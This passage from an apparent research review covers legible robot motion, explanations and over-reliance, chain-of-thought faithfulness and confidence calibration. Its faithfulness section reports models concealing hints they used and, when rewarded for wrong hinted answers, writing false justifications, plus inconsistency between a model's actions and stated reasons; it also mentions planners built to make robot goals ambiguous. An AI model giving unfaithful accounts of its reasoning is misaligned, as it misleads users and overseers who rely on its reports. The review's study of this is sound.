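Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a formula. After the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability of a goal G is

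P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

- P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far. Cost means whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as distance.
- V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the goal.
- exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

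The part in square brackets is the detour: the cost of reaching the goal by way of the path seen so far, minus the cost of going there directly. The legibility of a whole movement is then the average probability of the true goal, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(G_true | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here G_true is the robot's actual goal, ξ(t) is its position at time t, and both integrals run from the start of the movement to its end at time T. The weight f(t) can be T − t, which is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. Predictability has a simpler score, exp(−C), where C is the cost of the whole path.

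### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for the left of two goals, which are at (−3, 4) and (3, 4), each 5 units away. Paths are scored by length, with shorter ones better, and an observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely.

After one unit of travel on the straight path, the robot is at (−0.6, 0.8), which is 4 units from the left goal and √(3.6² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.82 units from the right goal. The detour is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 for the left goal and 1 + 4.82 − 5 = 0.82 for the right. The left goal therefore has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.82)) = 1 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.69.

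If the robot swings outward instead, one unit of travel could take it to (−0.95, 0.31). The left goal is then √(2.05² + 3.69²) ≈ 4.22 units away and the right goal √(3.95² + 3.69²) ≈ 5.41. The detours are 0.22 and 1.41, so the probability of the left goal is exp(−0.22) ÷ (exp(−0.22) + exp(−1.41)) ≈ 0.77. The observer is more confident in the left goal than if the robot had taken the straight path, even though the robot is further from that goal.

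The table shows how the probability of the left goal develops if the robot heads straight for it after the first unit.

| Distance travelled | Straight path | Outward path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Nearly all the benefit comes early, when a colleague most needs it. At constant speed and with the weight T − t, the legibility score for the whole movement rises from about 0.77 to about 0.81, while the path lengthens from 5 units to 5.22, or about 4%. A wider swing would add more length for little benefit. If the robot spent its first unit going directly left, to (−1, 0), the probability would still be about 0.77, but the extra length would rise to 0.47 units.

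These probabilities depend on how strongly the observer responds to cost. Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by λ, which represents the observer's inattention. If λ is 2 in this example, the probabilities after one unit fall from 0.69 and 0.77 to 0.60 and 0.64. As λ grows, the observer gets closer to guessing.

### What observers make of exaggerated movement

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong guesses scored zero, and right guesses scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones. Guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5.

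Other participants knew the goal, imagined the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. On average they rated the predictable movement 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate it higher when they watched HERB. When the experimenters asked five more people what they expected of HERB, each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. The model depends on knowing what observers think is efficient, and they may not agree on that for an unfamiliar machine.

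In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderately exaggerating a robot's path made its goal easier to infer, but beyond a certain point, further exaggeration left observers confused and less confident. They may conclude that the robot is broken or is pursuing some other goal. The legibility score in the paper's examples doesn't reflect this, because it keeps rising as the path swings further out. The remedy is to limit how far the path may depart from what people expect.

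If the robot's goal is between two others, exaggerating its path to either side suggests the wrong goal, so a straight path is best.

### Lights, speech and gestures

A robot can also signal its next move in other ways. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on the same robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short clips from a set of 78. The clips showed the robot meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move. After each clip, participants chose what the robot would do next from six options, then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were and how much they would trust it to move safely around people.

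Without any signal, participants correctly identified what the robot intended about 14% of the time, roughly the same as choosing at random among six options. They were right 44% of the time when the robot used its body, for example by leaning or pointing its arm into a turn, or by bowing or crouching to give way. They were right 58% of the time with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not improve on speech or text alone.

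People who saw body movement were about three times as accurate at predicting the robot's next move as those who saw no signal, but they were slightly less confident (about 4.2 against 4.7). Trust averaged about 4.5 with no signal and just above 5 when the robot announced its next move in speech or text, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The ranking probably overstates the advantage of words. The text and speech stated the answer, with phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and the videos showed an enlarged display to people who had nothing else to attend to. On a street, a pedestrian may be behind the robot, unable to hear it or unable to read the language. The body movements were hand-designed gestures that nobody had optimized for legibility. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that robots convey intent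 mainly through movement and use other cues to clarify what remains ambiguous. That seems reasonable for bystanders, who may never see or hear the other cues, but Cohen's results favour speech for a colleague who can hear the robot.

### Choosing which intention to show

Most studies of legible movement have used seated observers. Goyal and colleagues instead had 45 people walk up and down a hallway 2 metres wide, placing stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One moved to make its destination clear. Three showed which side the robot would pass on: one kept to a side picked at random, one chose the side it predicted the person would leave free, and one, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the two were already drifting towards. The fifth only avoided collisions.

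The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. It also shows people's ratings of the robot's competence, from 1 to 9.

| What the movement showed | Clear passage before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Side, reinforced as it emerged (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Side, adapted to the person | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
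| Side, picked at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing deliberate | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

The robot that made its destination clear did worst on both measures. Participants already knew it was going to the other end of the hallway. They needed to know which side to walk on, so the robot was signaling the wrong thing. Klein and colleagues' requirement that signals be pertinent applies to movement as much as to displays.

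There is less evidence that people inferred more from the better versions. They gave all five similar ratings when asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go. A robot that moves to one side early also clears a path whether or not anyone understands the movement, so the timings reflect both the signal and the robot getting out of the way.

In a second study, another 45 people did the same job while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only Social Momentum, the adaptive version and the version that just avoided collisions. A clear passage opened 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before with the adaptive version and 0.81 seconds before with the collision-avoidance version. People also changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the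 collision-avoidance version, but they no longer rated the robots differently. Legible movement can therefore make an encounter go more smoothly for someone who barely notices the robot, without improving how that person rates it.

### Showing a belief about the user's goal

A robot can also use movement to show what it has inferred a person wants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses the target and helps. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot has guessed, and so can't safely let go of the joystick.

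At each moment, the robot weighs how clear a move is against how much progress it makes toward the target the robot has inferred. A move is clear if a user who wanted that target would be much more likely to make it than a user who wanted the best rival target. The robot takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the target.

In a simulation with 20 people, the experimenters paused each attempt halfway and asked which of two targets the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right in 54% of trials, barely better than chance. They were right in 96% when the assistance gave moderate weight to clarity, and in 99% when it gave strong weight. They thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderate weight on clarity, and 99% with strong weight.

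Liu and colleagues then had 15 people use a joystick to steer a real robot arm toward one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10, but it took longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). In the simulation, participants found the strongest setting more intuitive than the moderate one but no more collaborative, and some found it too assertive.

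The study did not measure trust, but easing off the joystick is a form of reliance, which is appropriate when the robot has guessed correctly. A legible wrong guess could also help, because the user would see the mistake early. But the robot takes the most control when it is most confident, so a confident mistake might be easier to see and harder to correct. Liu and colleagues did not test that case.

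### From reading the goal to trusting the robot

The evidence that legible movement raises trust is mixed. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible movement improved performance and ratings such as trust and comfort when people worked with a physical robot. Cohen's participants predicted the robot far better but did not trust it significantly more. Goyal's participants rated some legible versions as more competent, but only when they were paying attention.

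It is also unclear whether legible movement should raise trust, because it shows where a robot's hand is going, but the person still has to judge whether it ought to go there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether legibility helps with that judgement in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They asked 60 people to supervise an arm that had to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and to grab it and redirect it whenever they saw fit. Each person watched 64 placements. The arm was on course to succeed in either 75% or 25% of them, and its movements were efficient, legible or deliberately misleading.

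Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately participants stepped in, even though they knew the right hole and an early view of the robot's goal should have told them whether to intervene. With ten people in each group, however, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The arm's competence mattered more. Unexpectedly, people over-relied on the worse robot and under-relied on the better one. They failed to correct 11% of the poor robot's mistakes, compared with 3% of the good robot's, and needlessly corrected 10% of the good robot's correct placements, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

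A robot can also use the same mathematics to conceal its goal. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a planner with a setting that adjusts the robot's motion from highly legible to deliberately ambiguous, though they have tested it only in simulation. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to plan paths that only some observers can read. People who have learned to rely on a robot's movements are therefore also relying on its designers not to make those movements misleading.

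### Acting out what a robot cannot do

A robot's movement can show what it is unable to do as well as what it is trying to do. A robot that tries to lift a cup that is too heavy may stop with its hand on the cup, and a bystander can't tell whether it is stuck, broken or waiting. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had the robot mime the rest of the task. Its hand stayed on the cup while its elbow rose, much as a person's body strains upward when lifting a heavy weight.

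The method keeps the hand fixed at the point of failure and looks for a movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base travel in the direction the hand would have gone. Copying the joint movements of a successful lift worked badly because the elbow moved down. In pilot studies with 60 people each, the attempt was clearest when the robot made it quickly, returned at a moderate speed and repeated it three times.

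In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the mimed attempt. The other half saw the best existing method, in which the robot repeatedly approached the object and stopped. Of those who saw the mime, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. The mime group also understood the cause of the failure better than the others did, but not as well as they understood the goal. On average, they ranked the correct cause second out of five, while the others ranked it third.

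Participants then compared the two robots and rated the one that mimed as more trustworthy, a better teammate and one they would be more willing to work with. Neither robot could do the job, so the difference can't reflect ability. Some of the extra trust may be deserved, because a colleague who shows plainly that a cup is too heavy is easier to help. But participants also found the miming robot more like an animated character, and the study did not test whether they then gave it more suitable work. The method covers only failures in which the hand can't move an object where it should go, so it can't show that a robot has failed to see something.

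### Showing the situations that matter most

A robot acts out a failure after it has reached its limit, but a person deciding whether to use the robot, or when to take over from it, needs to know its limits beforehand. An overall success rate doesn't show those limits, and watching the robot for a while may not help much either, because in most situations what the robot does hardly matters.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations in which the robot's choice matters a great deal. They call a situation s critical if

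max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

In this formula, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the robot takes that action in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The maximum and the mean are over all available actions, and t is a threshold set by the designer. Suppose a car on an empty road has three choices, with values of 10, 9 and 8. The best is only 1 above the average. If the car in front brakes hard, the values might be 10, −50 and −50. The average is then −30 and the gap is 40, so the situation is critical.

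The robot estimates the values itself, so the list shows what it has learned to treat as important, and a person can compare that with what is actually important. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a self-driving car treats red lights, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing as critical. One passenger sees that the empty crossing doesn't belong on the list and refuses to ride. Another accepts the ride but watches for pedestrians away from crossings, because the list didn't include any.

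Huang and colleagues tested this on 60 people with two driving programs in a simulator. The programs had similar crash rates, but one had trained for longer and could handle some simple traffic situations that the other could not. Each participant watched both programs in either ten critical situations, randomly chosen situations or a one-minute drive, then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations. Only those who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse program. Their answers to direct questions about trust differed in the same direction, but not significantly. As in the hallway, what people would do was a more sensitive measure than their reported feelings.

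With this method, users must know the task well to notice that the robot has left out a critical situation. In an earlier study with 72 people and the video game Pong, participants readily lost trust in a program after seeing it make a wrong move in a critical situation. But when a program's list left out a critical situation, they rated the program about as highly as one with a complete list.

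## Do explanations reveal an agent's reasons or only make it more persuasive?

Explanations can reveal an agent's reasons and make it more persuasive. People tend to accept an agent's advice more often when it comes with a reason, even if the advice is wrong. But a reason can also help them catch mistakes, provided they can check it easily. Tests of language models give grounds to doubt that the reason an agent gives is its real one.

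An explanation can describe what led an agent to its answer, or it can give reasons to believe the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models normally give the second kind. If someone asks whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the model answers and adds some population figures. The figures are relevant to whether the answer is right, but the model may not have used them to reach it.

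### What a reason is good for

People make sense of each other's behaviour through goals and beliefs. If a colleague says she is leaving a meeting early to catch a five o'clock train, the others know where she is going, and anyone who has heard that the train is cancelled can tell her. If an agent stated its reasons, people might be able to predict and correct its behaviour in the same way. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) argues that explanations help people and agents understand each other, which builds trust and makes more sophisticated collaboration possible.

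Kim and colleagues describe research suggesting that people often judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds instead of working through it. People may also assume that a system is trustworthy simply because it explains itself.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds and colleagues taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations. Its software combined a planner, which learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, with a touch model, which chose the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times. It did best with both parts together. The planner alone and the touch model alone did about equally well overall, but the touch model did better on a bottle with a cap that has to be pinched.

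The experimenters then showed 150 people videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw the planner's steps as the robot chose them, a live picture of the forces on its gripper, both of these, or a written summary at the end. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues give these averages:

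| Explanation | Trust in the robot's ability | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

Showing people the robot's planned steps raised their trust and improved their predictions. Showing them the forces did not significantly improve either, although the touch model mattered as much as the planner for opening bottles, and more for the pinch cap. The explanation that raised trust the most therefore left out much of what made the robot good at opening bottles. Edmonds and colleagues suspect that force readings are too tedious to make the robot seem like a rational agent.

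The experiment used correct predictions as a second measure of trust, but they are better read as a measure of understanding, because a person can confidently predict that a robot will fail. The written summary, for example, significantly improved predictions without raising trust. The planned steps added ten points of trust, but the reason is less clear. Every group had seen the same robot succeed once and fail once. The steps may have given people a better idea of what it could do, or just made it look competent. The experiment didn't test whether people could tell which attempts would succeed.

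### Right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed an experiment that could separate better judgement from persuasion. They noticed that earlier studies had paired people with much more accurate AI systems. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. People improved by following the more accurate AI, but it would have done better without them. Explanations would prove useful if they helped the pair do better than either the person or the AI alone.

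Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

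People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when the screen also highlighted phrases that supported the AI's answer. Explaining the AI's answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right. On beer reviews and logic questions, it reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

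Better explanations didn't solve the problem. On the reviews, phrases chosen by a researcher worked no better than phrases chosen by software. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote arguments for the right and wrong options in the same style, so a sensible-looking argument was little help in judging which option was correct. The team also tried explaining the AI's top two answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting its answer didn't tell them which one was right, and they weren't significantly more accurate overall.

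Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues think participants, who learned the correct answer after each review, may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and become warier of it.

Language models attach explanations to their answers without being asked. To test the effect of these explanations, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. Unknown to participants, half of the replies were wrong. Replies came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column is calculated from the other two.

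| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Someone who accepted every answer from Theta would have scored 50%. People with no explanation or sources scored lower because the experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

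Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5, a small net gain. But when Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. It also cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, which removed another chance of finding the mistake. Sources worked better than explanations, since people who had them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

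Asking for further explanation may not help much either. In a preliminary study, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or say why the answer might be wrong. Across 47 second attempts, people became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8, but changed their answer in only 3.

### The cost of checking

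Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people don't inevitably follow an agent that explains itself. They weigh, not always consciously, the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that a correct answer is worth 10 points and the agent is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 points on average and takes no effort. If checking always leads to the correct answer, it adds 2 points on average, so a person should check only when avoiding the effort is worth less than 2 points to them.

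- An easy problem might cost 1 point of effort to solve. People will catch the agent's mistakes whether or not it explains itself.
- A hard problem might cost 6. People will accept the agent's answer unless an explanation brings the cost of checking down to, say, 1. An explanation that costs 5 to work through changes nothing.
- If a correct answer to the hard problem is worth 40 points, checking adds 8, and even the laborious explanation is worth reading.

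By the same calculation, explanations will probably help less as agents improve. If the agent were right 99% of the time, checking a 10-point answer would add only 0.1 points on average. People would then have little reason to read even a very clear explanation, though the remaining mistakes could still be serious.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to pick the right exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. For some, the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In a study of 340 people, highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the small or medium-sized ones. The researchers had expected it to reduce over-reliance in the medium-sized mazes too.

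Other participants saw the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied about as much as people who got no explanation. In another study of 114 people, over-reliance fell when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The explanation that made mistakes easiest to spot turned the path blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though that is a very small group.

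This account fits many of the other results. To check whether a highlighted phrase fairly represents a beer review, a person has to read the rest of the review, which is the whole task. Checking an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering the question. The operators of unmanned vehicles in Mercado's study, by contrast, could compare the agent's reasons with messages they had already received. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet, so only those given links could verify the facts in Theta's explanations. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question, and 189 of the 308 participants never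 opened one.

The account fits less well when explanations make people rely more on wrong answers. If an explanation takes too much effort to check, it should have no effect, as with the written directions in the maze. Yet explanations increased over-reliance in Kim's experiment and on two of Bansal's three tasks. A likely reason is that a fluent paragraph gives people an argument to believe, while a list of turns does not. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw.

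People also fail to make checks that take almost no effort. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% against 83%), but 70% is still high given that the evidence against the answer was in the same paragraph.

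### Explaining a surprise

In *The Journey or the Destination*, the robot that explained its change of route kept people's trust, while the one that gave no explanation lost some of it. The first robot said it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. This was true for about half of the people who heard it, and their team arrived two minutes early. For the others it was wrong because the riverbed had turned to quicksand, and their team missed its supply drop.

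After participants learned the outcome, they still rated the explaining robot 0.8 points higher than the silent one on a seven-point scale. Whether the robot succeeded made a difference of 1.6 points. A robot that had explained itself but misjudged the river and failed got ratings not significantly different from those of a robot that had silently succeeded. Explaining raised people's ratings of the robot's ability and integrity, but not of its benevolence.

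The timing of an explanation may also matter. During a training mission in the experiment, the robot's routine updates did not affect trust, probably because participants had already watched a video of the route. Its messages did affect trust once it departed from what they expected. *The Journey or the Destination* also cites a driving study in which explanations strengthened trust more when they came before an event than after it. An early explanation can do more than reassure people if they can object. Participants in the robot experiment had to follow the robot whatever they thought of its reason. The paper endorses a proposal that robots should ask permission before departing from a plan, or that people should decide beforehand when robots may do so.

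Communication before the work can also make people less careful when they check it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. People who had been asked the questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

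People were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants a professional to fit the lock and respect that wish, but overlook the requirement to have it fitted within a week. Asking the question gives no reason to think the assistant's answer is right, but people seem to have taken its attention to their wishes as a sign that it had attended to everything else.

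### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer or action. The planned steps in the bottle experiment were faithful, though incomplete, because they came from the planner that helped choose the robot's actions. A language model's explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, because the model can generate a plausible reason for an answer whether or not that reason played any part in it.

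An explanation's faithfulness may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. Reliable population figures are enough to check the answer about Brazil, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict what the agent will do next or judge whether it is working acceptably.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model first chose. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question, then answer C once someone adds a note that the answer key lists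 C. If its chain of thought justifies C on chemical grounds without mentioning the note, it omits the probable cause of the switch.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of saying they had used the hints.

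Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them, a point Exame also reports. In the chemistry example, the note might lead the model to consider C first and find a real argument for it, and that argument would be part of how it reached the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore best read as measuring how often the models disclosed an influence, and they don't show that the rest of the reasoning was invented. Disclosure still matters to a colleague. A doctor would give less weight to a diagnosis on learning that the agent had started from a note in the patient's file, even if the symptoms it listed were real.

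Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. But the UK AI Security Institute more recently found significant inconsistency between an advanced model's actions and its justifications for them, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Newer models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining, the first stage of training, improves. A chain of thought could therefore be accurate in every line and still omit much of what led to the answer.

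## Can an agent tell how sure it is and ask for help when it should?

An agent can do both to some extent. A language model can often give some indication of which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but its default wording conveys little of this. Training can make its stated confidence more informative. A robot can use past cases to decide when to ask for help, and one method for this has a statistical guarantee that holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

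A confidence signal could help Ann even if the agent never revealed its real reasons, as long as the agent was less confident when its advice was wrong.

### Ways to estimate confidence

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they assign a probability to each possible next token. Estimating confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer takes little computation, but companies that sell access to models often hide them. These probabilities also reflect how likely the wording was, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, so a model can be unsure of the wording but sure of the answer. When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning has usually settled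 on an answer by the time it writes the final version, so the tokens look almost certain even if the answer is wrong.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. Software groups the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. This often works well, but it requires several runs for each question, and a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it every time.

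The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. It can answer with a percentage or a hedge such as "I'm not sure". This takes almost no extra effort and works with any model. Hedges are the only one of these signals that people hear in ordinary conversation.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that prove correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

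ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. A score of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

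Suppose four agents each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on five (three right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% on six (all right), 85% on four (none right) | 0.37 | 1 |
| D | 90% on five (all right), 20% on five (one right) | 0.05 | 0.92 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which answers to check. Agent B varies its confidence, but the variation doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. This gap of 0.3 applies to half of its answers, so its calibration error is 0.15. Pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower confidence in six and the same confidence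 in twelve, so the AUROC is (6 + 12 ÷ 2) ÷ 24 = 0.5.

Agent C is badly overconfident, but a colleague who had learned that the answers C gives with 85% confidence are always wrong would find it more useful than A. A newcomer would have no reason to check those answers. Agent D is the best partner for someone who takes its stated confidence literally, since they would check five answers and find all four mistakes.

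### What models convey by default

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. To score hedges, the researchers had people rate how confident thousands of sentences sounded, then trained a small program to predict those ratings, so the scores show how much a reader could learn from a model's wording. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

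| Model | Ordinary answer | With an instruction to hedge when unsure | With a request for a number | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

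The wording of GPT-5's ordinary answers didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling the models to hedge improved every model in the table, though GPT-5 only slightly. Asking for a numerical confidence rating instead worked much better for GPT-5 and much worse for Claude Sonnet 4, so designers can't assume a method that suits one model will suit another. Calibration was also poor. Telling the models to hedge cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47.

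### Whether a hedge has a fixed meaning

Hedges could still be useful if each model used them consistently in its own way. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was about 80% confident, people would misread it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and finding the share that did not contradict it. They averaged these estimates for each hedge the model used.

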